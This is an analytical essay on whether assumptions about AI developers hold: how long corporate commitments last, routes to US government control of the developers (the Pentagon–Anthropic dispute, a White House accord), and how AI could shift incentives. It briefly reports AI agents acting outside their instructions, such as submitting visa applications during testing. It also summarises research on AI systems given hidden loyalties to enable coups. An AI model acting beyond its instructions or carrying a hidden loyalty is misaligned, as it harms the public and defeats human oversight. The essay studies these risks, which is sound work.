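Even a statute may let a company decide most of what its safety framework says. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law would make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, but it would do little to stop the company from changing the framework first.

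### AI progress or ordinary growth

Companies in other industries have abandoned similar promises. In 2009 Facebook gave its users a vote on changes to its rules, binding if at least 30% took part. In December 2012, seven months after going public, it held a vote on abolishing this system. About 88% of voters wanted to keep it, but turnout was far below 30%. Facebook abolished the system less than four years after introducing it, for reasons unrelated to AI.

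AI also does not yet seem to have made corporate commitments unusually short-lived. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted about two and a half years, and OpenAI's profit cap and Google's weapons pledge each lasted more than six. All three fall within the one to ten years that Williamson expected for governance arrangements.

The timing suggests a larger role for AI. Google's pledge, OpenAI's profit cap, Anthropic's pause commitment and Meta's open leading models all ended between February 2025 and April 2026. The four cases were chosen because they changed, so they prove little, but unrelated companies that were only maturing would probably have changed at more scattered times. Competition over AI was intensifying in those months. A new US administration had also just taken office, and its hostility to AI regulation could explain part of the cluster.

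The companies' own explanations also suggest that AI played a part. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 because better models needed more computing power. When Anthropic's leaders rewrote their policy, they saw a reasonable chance of crossing its higher thresholds within two years, according to Karnofsky. But he also wrote that the main reason for the rewrite was to correct flaws in the original design, which a company in any industry might do after two years' experience.

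AI progress and the companies' fast growth are hard to separate as causes of these changes, because the progress produced most of the growth. Forecasts still depend on which is the main cause. If it is growth, commitments should become more stable as the companies mature, and today's failure rate probably overstates the rate in later years. If it is AI progress, each capability jump will change how hard the existing policies are to keep, and commitments will fail fastest when strategists most need them. The cluster of changes in 2025 and 2026 makes the second possibility somewhat more likely, though a few more years of data could easily reverse that judgement.

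## How governments take control of AI developers

A company's policies matter to a planner only while the company makes its own decisions. Sample claim 4, that private firms decide which frontier models to release in the United States, was still true in December 2026. But federal officials were much more involved with those firms than two years earlier. They had blacklisted one leading developer, held early talks about buying shares in others, and persuaded six technology companies to sign a safety accord.

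### Six degrees of state control

| Degree | Who can start it | Law it needs | How fast | Claims about the firm it makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | An agency that buys from the firm | Existing procurement law | Days to weeks | The firm sets the terms on which the government uses its models |
| Voluntary review before release | The president or an agency, if the firm agrees | None | Days to weeks | Officials first see a model when the public does |
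| Mandatory licensing | Congress | A new statute, usually followed by a regulation | Usually years | The firm decides which models to release |
| Compulsory orders | The president | The Defense Production Act | Days | The firm chooses which customers to serve first |
| Part-ownership | The president and the firm together, or Congress alone | Authority to spend money, or a new statute if the firm refuses | Weeks | Private investors own the whole firm |
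| Full takeover | Congress, or the president under an existing statute | A statute, and compensation for the owners | Days if the statute exists, otherwise months or years | Nearly everything about its board, rivals and pledges |

The table is ordered roughly by how much of a firm's decision-making the government could take over if it used each power fully. A government can skip steps, and the order is not exact. For example, a small shareholding without votes gives officials less say over a release than a licensing law would, but a president can arrange the shareholding much faster.

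Voluntary review already existed when a strategist would have written claim 4. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. The useful baseline is therefore what officials could do then, not a complete lack of contact with developers.

Licensing is the lowest degree of government control at which claim 4 plainly fails, because a company that needs a licence can't decide alone whether to release a model. It is also the slowest to introduce, because Congress would have to pass a statute and an agency would then have to write the rules. Writing rules took about four years on average in GAO's sample. Congress could avoid most of that delay by banning unlicensed releases in the statute itself and letting the agency issue interim rules.

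The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and fill them before its other orders. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company was already preparing to do. The act would probably give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a model that a developer already sells. It is much less clear that officials could use it to demand a version without the developer's restrictions, because Commerce Department regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities, and an ambitious administration might try to apply that power to computing.

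President Biden required AI developers to report large training runs under a milder part of the Defense Production Act, the power to collect information from industry. When President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025, the government gave up a compulsory power over them. Planners at the end of 2024 would therefore have been wrong to assume that state control could only increase.

A government can become a part-owner of a company within weeks if the company agrees. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that the chief executive of Intel, the chipmaker, resign. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion in grants that officials had already awarded but not yet paid. The chief executive stayed, and the government took no seat on the board.

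A full takeover would be far more expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors value the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Compensation for one or two of them could exceed the $700 billion that Congress authorised during the 2008 financial crisis.

### What earlier takeovers changed

The United States has taken over large industries before. How quickly it could act and whether its control lasted depended mostly on whether Congress had already passed a law allowing the takeover.

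In August 1916 Congress passed an army spending bill with a clause that let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. President Wilson used it on 26 December 1917, when congestion was holding up war supplies, and federal control of the railways began two days later. Congress did not settle the terms of compensation until March 1918. The government returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, after 26 months.

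Shareholders still owned the railways under government control and received a guaranteed income based on recent earnings. Most of the officers who ran the trains kept their jobs but now answered to a federal director general, who raised wages and freight rates and pooled the equipment of rival companies. The claim that railways compete for freight was false for two years, even though private investors still owned them.

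In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No law authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 but decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3 on 2 June, 55 days after his order. During those 55 days, the steel companies' own presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf, and the disputed pay rise did not take effect.

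The steel case is the main legal obstacle to a president who wants to seize an AI developer by executive order alone, but it protects developers less than it protected steelmakers. The ruling came 55 days after the seizure, which is a long time in an industry where companies replace their leading models every few months. A court can also return a steel mill more or less intact, but it could not reliably undo officials' copying of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

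Congress can go much further than a president. The Atomic Energy Act gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material, in effect barred private companies from owning reactors, and made most nuclear information secret by default. It was signed on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The precedent fits AI imperfectly, because the government had paid to create the nuclear industry and had few private owners to displace. Outside organisations also kept doing much of the work. For instance, the University of California continued to run the Los Alamos laboratory. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954.

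A government can gain control of a company by lending to it, before owning it, as the United States did with General Motors. The Treasury began lending to GM in December 2008. In March 2009, before the government owned a controlling stake, the administration got the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June, and by 10 July a new company, about 61% owned by the Treasury, had bought its best assets. Officials promised to leave daily management alone, and GM kept making many of the same cars. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost more than $10 billion on GM overall.

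In each industry, many of the same people kept doing the work, while the government took over some of the most important decisions. Four American cases, three of them connected with war, are a small sample, but they suggest that claims about who does the work are more likely to stay true after a takeover than claims about who makes the decisions.

AI developers may be an exception, because their staff can leave so easily. In 2023, OpenAI's directors reversed their firing of Sam Altman within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A government that seized a railway still had the tracks if the workers quit, but one that seized an AI developer against its researchers' wishes might keep the computers and existing models and lose the people who could build the next one.

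### Forecasts of a government project

The best-known forecast of a takeover is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies, and that officials would not leave a decisive military technology to a start-up once they understood what it was. He thought the project could go ahead without formal nationalization. Developers might form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, or become contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

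"Some form of project" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether it has happened. By December 2026, no publicly known project came close to what Aschenbrenner described. But he compared the likely course of events to early 2020, when officials who had mostly ignored a pandemic drastically changed policy within weeks. If that comparison is right, the lack of a public project by the end of 2026 is only weak evidence against his prediction.

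Recognising the importance of AI can evidently lead a government to leave developers alone. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the president called AI bigger than the industrial revolution and gave its importance as a reason for not restricting it. This is a better reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's expectation that officials would take control once they grasped how important AI was.

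*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a more detailed scenario about a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain. Its main predictions about state control in the United States were these:

- In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly begins contracting directly with OpenBrain.
- In early 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, and considers nationalization but decides against it.
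- In October 2027, after a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be misaligned, the government and the company set up a joint oversight committee.
- In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and transfer most of their computing power to it.

The scenario also had China merge its leading developers' research into a state-run project in mid-2026, which had not visibly happened by December.

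In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were roughly on track. The grades provide little evidence about state control, because the scenario placed nearly all of that after 2025. If political events were delayed in proportion to the technology, the oversight committee would form around early 2029.

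The prediction about defence contracts was broadly right, but its date was too late. The Pentagon publicly awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, more than a year before the scenario had it quietly hiring OpenBrain. Neither forecast included the Pentagon's later decision to force out one of those companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

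The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September the department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

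In February 2026, according to press reports at the time, officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic kept its two restrictions. On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the company two notices applying the label, each under a different procurement law. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for his department.

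Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one of the designations in March. In August she struck it down because the department had punished the company for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by 2 votes to 1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block tasks the department thought its contract allowed. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law concerned the company's conduct, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson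 wrote in her dissent that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that under the ruling, the government could use a law against hostile foreign actors on any of its contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the administration opposed the request. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

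If Anthropic wins, its victory will come after the Pentagon has already replaced its products. The department said in September that it had stopped using them, about six months after the notices and while the case was still before the appeals court. A planner who waited for a final judgment would have kept believing for months that the US military relied on Claude.

Because of the dispute, it was no longer true that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms of use. Much less changed elsewhere. Anthropic kept both restrictions, the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and the company continued to release models to the public.

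The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested Claim 4 only indirectly, because the Pentagon wanted to use the model more freely and was not trying to keep it off the market. Other developers have nonetheless seen the consequences they could face for refusing the government. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the break. A company that depends on federal customers might find it hard to refuse an informal request to delay a release, even though no law would require it to agree.

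### From a cancelled order to an accord

Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that the president was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 with a 90-day review window for new models. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the window would slow American developers in their race with China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release.

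Two chief executives and a presidential adviser helped cut the review window by two thirds, though none of them had a formal say over the order. In this case developers informally influenced officials, whereas strategists usually worry about officials gaining informal power over developers.

Three days later the president told reporters that his administration would consider a plan for the public to own part of the AI companies. Buntz also cites a report that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

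These proposals would transfer very different amounts of control. A 5% stake without votes would give the government almost none, while half the stock of an ordinary company would give it nearly full control. At Anthropic, however, the founders could still outvote the government with their special share, so a statute would have to address such arrangements. Government ownership also hurts a developer commercially. In a LinkedIn post that Buntz quotes, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, warned that people abroad would distrust a developer partly owned by Washington, much as the United States distrusts the Chinese company Huawei.

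By late September several AI executives were publicly calling for a slower pace, and their companies had reported a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. On 29 September the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, it sets out four layers of control:

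- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of the four layers includes a government official, and the accord is voluntary. The president described it as "self-policing". The accord may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter points out that regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice or, if the company is listed, as a misstatement to investors. The government could also write the same standards into its contracts, and the accord suggests that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

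Executive Order 14434, which the president signed the same day, tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that existing law gives the old one and puts no duties on companies. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. A broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover, but only Congress can adopt one.

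On 4 October 2026 the president created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had publicly pressed Anthropic to give up its restrictions. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force commissioned studies at its first meeting of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, of biosecurity, and of control over models and accountability for them.

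Clayton's remarks suggest more supervision, not control of releases. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton's example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through a State Department website during testing. He said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. He did not cite a law that required Anthropic to obey, and the company had obvious reasons to cooperate without one. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes an earlier interview in which he rejected the idea of pausing AI development.

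On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, officials met representatives of the six companies and set some deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The schedule lets officials check whether the companies are keeping what had been a general promise, although the White House announced no penalty for missing the deadlines.

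### Whether nationalization has begun

Kalash argues that governments have already begun to take control of AI developers. In his view they usually start with shareholdings, subsidies, large contracts, export controls and national security vetoes, rather than by seizing a company. He can point to examples of most of these, including the American stake in Intel and Indian support for the developer Sarvam AI. He thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

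Kalash is right that small powers can add up, and that a planner who watches only for a seizure will miss them. But the definition is too broad to help much with claim 4. Defence manufacturers have depended on government contracts and export licences for decades, and most people would still call them private. As of December 2026, none of the measures on Kalash's list had given American officials a veto over the release of a model.

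Part-ownership could even weaken a government's control over a developer. Kalash warns that a government with shares in a developer might investigate it less aggressively and hesitate to enforce competition law against it. The same conflict of interest could make officials less willing to delay a profitable release. Developers would then be freer to release what they like, even though they were no longer wholly private.

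Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes moves towards government control. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that strict central control of AI or computing would require intrusive surveillance, hold back useful inventions and concentrate power dangerously. He prefers existing law combined with flexible standards that companies, officials and outside experts develop together. His view of what governments should do is compatible with Kalash's claim about what they are already doing.

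The accord looks much like the flexible arrangements Thierer favours. For a forecast, the important disagreement is whether such arrangements replace compulsory control or prepare the way for it. Recent history supports either answer. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House, and about three months later the president's executive order made some reporting compulsory. His successor then cancelled the order, which he could do alone because it did not rest on a new statute.

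In December 2026, review before release was voluntary for the industry as a whole. Government purchases came with conditions, which the Pentagon had enforced harshly against one company. Government part-ownership of developers had been discussed and proposed in a bill, but had not gone further. Congress had not introduced licensing, and the president had not used the Defense Production Act to control a release. Anthropic itself announced the November pause in its general release of new advanced models.

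Claim 4 was therefore true of formal power. It was also mostly true of actual power, but by a smaller margin than at the end of 2024. Developers now have a standing invitation to show officials their models a month early, a schedule of safety checks to meet, and a clear example of how a dispute with the government can hurt a company. If the leading companies start submitting every model and holding back whenever reviewers object, the claim will be false in practice even though no law has changed. The best early evidence will be what a developer does the first time reviewers ask it to wait when it doesn't want to.

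## How AI could change the incentives behind institutional behaviour

When reviewers ask a developer to wait, its response will depend on what it would gain and lose by waiting. Many strategists who accept that laws, pledges and owners can change quickly still trust claims about incentives, because they expect incentives to outlast institutions. The Dominican Republic replaced its constitution many times while its rulers still wanted to stay in power, and OpenAI still wanted customers after it changed its ownership. On this view, a planner can ignore much of the institutional detail and base plans on what the people in charge want.

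Sample claim 5, that rivalry stops any one developer from slowing down alone, is about incentives. Of the five claims, it looked the least likely to go out of date.

### Four parts of an incentive claim

Claim 5 depends on four facts: who decides, what they value, what they can do and what they must give up to do it, and what they expect others to do. A change in any one of these can make the claim false.

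| Part | In claim 5 | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executives and directors, whom investors and staff can pressure | AI systems take over some decisions, or the company needs so few staff that their threats to leave lose force |
| What they value | Revenue, survival, prestige, safety | New people take charge, or experience with AI changes what the present leaders fear |
| What they can do, and at what cost | Carry on, delay a release or stop training | Accidents become more expensive, or a short lead becomes more valuable |
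| What they expect others to do | Rivals will carry on | Better monitoring lets a company see whether its rivals have stopped |

What decision-makers value probably changes slowly, at least while the same people are in charge, and this is usually what people have in mind when they say that incentives last. Other things that shape incentives, such as how much a company depends on its staff, can change much faster. In 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back its chief executive by threatening to leave. If AI did most of the research, the same threat would be much less effective.

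AI could also affect a single part in opposite directions. If AI systems speed up AI research, a company that pauses for two months falls further behind than it used to, which makes claim 5 more likely to hold. But more capable systems can do more damage when they go wrong, which gives the company a stronger reason to pause.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued about a version of this problem for fifty years. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the models then used to compare government policies. Economists estimated from past data how firms and households responded to taxes, prices and incomes, and assumed the responses would stay the same under a new policy. But those responses depend partly on people's expectations, which a new policy can change.

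One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, the interest rate is 14% and 15% of the machine wears out each year. A firm buys one, uses it for a year and sells what is left. The firm pays $114 including interest and gets back $85, so a year's use costs $29.

Now suppose a government credit covers 10% of the price of new machines. The firm pays $90, or $102.60 with interest. Next year, buyers will pay $85 for the used machine if the credit has ended, but only $76.50 if it is still available, because they could then get a new machine for $90.

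| What firms expect | A year's use without the credit | A year's use with the credit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| The credit comes once and never returns | $29.00 | $17.60 | $11.40 |
| The credit comes and goes every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In the last row, a firm that buys in a year without the credit pays full price and then has to sell when new machines are cheap, so it has a strong reason to wait. If investment rises in proportion to the saving, the on-and-off credit has about seven times the effect of the permanent one, the same ratio Lucas calculated. He got a ratio of about 4.5 for a credit that typically stays off for five years and on for one.

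The firms have the same goal and get the same 10% credit in every row, but an economist who had only seen firms respond to a permanent credit would badly underestimate their response to a temporary one.

An AI strategist could make the same mistake by concluding from voluntary safety commitments that developers tend to volunteer for safety measures. Many developers made these commitments in 2023 and 2024, when it was reasonable to expect legislation to follow, and some may have been trying to influence or forestall it. If they stop expecting a law, these companies may volunteer for less even if their aims haven't changed.

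The usual remedy is to base forecasts on people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources, which economists call deep parameters. If these stay the same under a new policy, an economist can work out how people would respond to it. But Lucas thought this worked only when people understood the policy and could form reasonable expectations about it. He doubted that anyone could accurately work out the effects of the American investment credit of 1962, because it was so new that nobody knew what rule the government was following.

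A large jump in AI capability would be at least as unfamiliar, and it would also directly change technology, one of the deep parameters. Lucas acknowledged in a footnote that new technology shifts the relationships in economic models too. Researchers studying the effects of AI can't treat technology as a slow background trend, as those studying interest rates often can.

### How much the critique matters in practice

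Economists widely accept the logic of the Lucas critique but have had trouble finding its effects in data. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found almost no empirical evidence for the critique, and several studies that contradicted it for particular economic relationships.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, also tested the remedy by comparing simple models, which extend past patterns of inflation and output, with models built on people's aims and expectations. They used American data from 1966 to 1997, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's sharp change of policy in October 1979. If Lucas was right, the simple models should have changed more than the others at that point.

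The simple model showed less evidence of change after 1979 than the two models with explicit expectations. If nothing had changed, differences as large as those between the periods before and after 1979 would arise by chance about 35% of the time for the simple model. The probability was 0.15% for the better-fitting model with explicit expectations and practically zero for the other. If a theory about what people want is wrong, a forecast based on it may be worse than one that simply extends the past.

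The simple model didn't pass every test. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a change instead of fixing it in advance, they found moderate evidence of one in 1983. Lubik and Surico later argued that the usual tests were too weak because the random shocks hitting the economy had also changed in size, which made shifts in people's behaviour harder to detect. After allowing for this, they found such shifts.

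For an ordinary change, such as a new president or chief executive, the past pattern is probably as good a guide for a planner as a theory of motives. The reassuring tests are much less relevant to a jump in AI capability. Estrella and Fuhrer warned that a model's stability through past changes does not guarantee its stability through future ones.

### How an institution can weaken its own support

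Lucas was concerned with new policies, which change incentives from outside. Incentives can also change through an institution's own effects over many years, as Avner Greif and David Laitin (2004) explained in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*. They used the term quasi-parameters for conditions that look fixed to anyone making a decision today but that the institution is slowly altering. If these changes make people's existing behaviour worthwhile in a wider range of circumstances, the institution reinforces itself. If the range shrinks, the institution undermines itself, and eventually a small shock can end it.

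The main historical example compares medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading republics with powerful rival clans. From 1194 Genoa hired an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers. He kept the peace by being ready to join whichever side was attacked. This worked for a long time, but each clan still had good reason to arm itself in case the arrangement broke down. As the clans grew stronger, the *podestà*'s small force was less able to deter them. Venice chose its officials in ways that made it hard for any clan to reward its own members, so clan loyalty became less useful and the system grew more secure.

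In both cities, an observer could have correctly said that the clans had good reason to keep the peace. In Genoa, that claim was slowly becoming less reliable even while the peace held. A strategist who relies on an incentive should therefore ask how the resulting behaviour affects the conditions that support the incentive.

The conditions that shape institutions' incentives used to take generations to change. AI could change some of them much faster, including how many soldiers an army needs and how much of a government's revenue comes from wages.

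### Governments that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on those citizens. Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, fight wars and staff the offices that carry out government decisions. A government that treats them badly risks a weaker economy, an unreliable army and uncooperative officials. If AI does most of the work citizens now do, elections may continue as before, but a government will lose much less by ignoring voters.

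A state that keeps people in jobs that AI does better may fall behind its rivals. This gives each government a reason to replace them, even if nobody plans the overall outcome. AI systems also appeal to rulers because AI that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build up power of its own. The change can start before the technology is ready, because companies and workers who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to invest in learning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

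The United States is still far from this point. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. That share is easy to track from year to year, so a planner could notice if the government began to depend on AI companies' profits instead.

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources and so need their taxpayers less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the text that AI systems process, uses the comparison to argue that governments should introduce such a tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is clearly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens little say but have spent a good deal of their oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services.

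Even the effect of oil income on political rights is uncertain. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found little sign that growing resource income made them more authoritarian, whereas Michael Ross concluded in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil helps existing autocracies survive. The evidence therefore gives only moderate support to the fear that democracies would soon stop serving their citizens once they no longer needed their taxes.

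However, oil doesn't replace soldiers or officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with what might happen if AI did. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an assault on the Russian parliament, but commanders of an elite KGB unit would not carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

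- A head of government or a military leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
- Someone who helps to build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which would stay in place when governments and armies adopted them.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

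The outcome of a coup depends on officers' expectations as well as their loyalty. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers try to join whichever side they think will win, because they want to avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore have to convince officers that success is certain, and they often fail to. If plotters had enough obedient machines, they would not have to convince anyone.

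The claim that soldiers would refuse to support a coup in an established democracy is still reasonable, since armies still consist mostly of people. But it could suddenly stop being true, even if the laws on who commands the armed forces stayed the same. A coup's chances might barely change when a tenth of an army is automated, then rise sharply once enough of it is automated to hold the capital. Davidson and colleagues recommend building military AI to refuse illegal orders, checking it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems. These measures would try to recreate deliberately the protection that human soldiers have provided without anyone designing it.

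### Whether abundance would reduce conflict

AI might also make rivals more willing to cooperate. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no country in an AI arms race can be confident of winning, because none can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will build or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. AI could also produce enormous economic growth and let countries build defences and check compliance with agreements on a scale that is now impractical. Each country would then gain more from a secure share of that growth than from a risky attempt to dominate the others.

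Drexler does not expect governments to change course now. He wants researchers to prepare plans for cooperation that governments could adopt late in the race, when the risks have become harder to ignore.

Economic growth alone does not make a country less willing to gamble if its leaders care only about the average result. Suppose they can accept half of an economy worth 100, or gamble on taking all of it, with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. They will gamble, because the gamble is worth 60 on average and half the economy is worth 50. If the economy were ten times larger, the choice would be between 600 and 500, and they would still gamble.

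Abundance changes the choice only if extra wealth becomes less valuable as a country gets richer. If 400 is enough for everything its leaders want, half of the larger economy satisfies them, and they have no reason to accept a 40% risk of losing it. This decline in value is plausible for food, medicine and comfort, but less so for military strength and status, which depend on being ahead of someone else. A larger economy alone would not persuade the Chinese leaders Friedman described, who might prefer a weaker AI they control to a stronger one they share.

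Uncertainty about who would win is probably the stronger half of the argument. In the example with an economy of 100, lowering the chance of success from 60% to 40% makes sharing the better choice. But this half depends on leaders recognising their uncertainty, and leaders who start wars often expect to win.

### Resistance before the technology arrives

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that reinforce the loss of human influence and very few that would slow it. In their scenario, people lose their jobs, their bargaining power and eventually their say in government with little resistance. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and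 Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

However, the machine-breakers mostly lost. The British government made breaking textile machinery punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss resistance, and they think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

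Much of this disagreement is about timing. People have a good chance of changing the outcome if they resist while governments still need their work and cooperation, but they may have very little if they wait until AI can run the economy and police the streets. Jedlička gives a reason to expect them to act early. People respond to what they think is coming, so the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt politics before anyone builds it. He calls this "social singularity" and compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

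This could make a forecast self-defeating. If enough people believe that AI will take away their influence, they may vote for restrictions that prevent it. The local measures against data centres that American voters passed in November 2026 partly fit this idea, but many of those voters were also worried about electricity bills and other costs they could already see. Jedlička doesn't offer a way to predict when resistance will appear or how strong it will be, so his argument widens the range of possible outcomes but does little to show which is most likely.

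The timing of people's expectations about AI adds something to the Lucas critique. A planner who watches only what AI systems can do may miss a change in incentives that begins when people come to expect more of those systems. When a company's leaders, its investors or the public start taking a capability seriously could matter as much as when it arrives.

### Incentives that are likely to last

Some incentives should survive even large changes in technology, and the best arguments for this don't depend on what any particular person wants. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that profitable companies can dominate a market even if no company tries to maximise profits, because those that lose money eventually disappear. The same reasoning applies if AI systems make a company's decisions. Organisations that neglect their own survival will generally be rarer than those that don't.

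Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states compete for security, whatever kind of government they have, because no higher authority protects them. AI does not by itself create such an authority, so on his account the rivalry would continue. Even the argument about gradual disempowerment depends on competition, because competition pushes states and companies to replace people.

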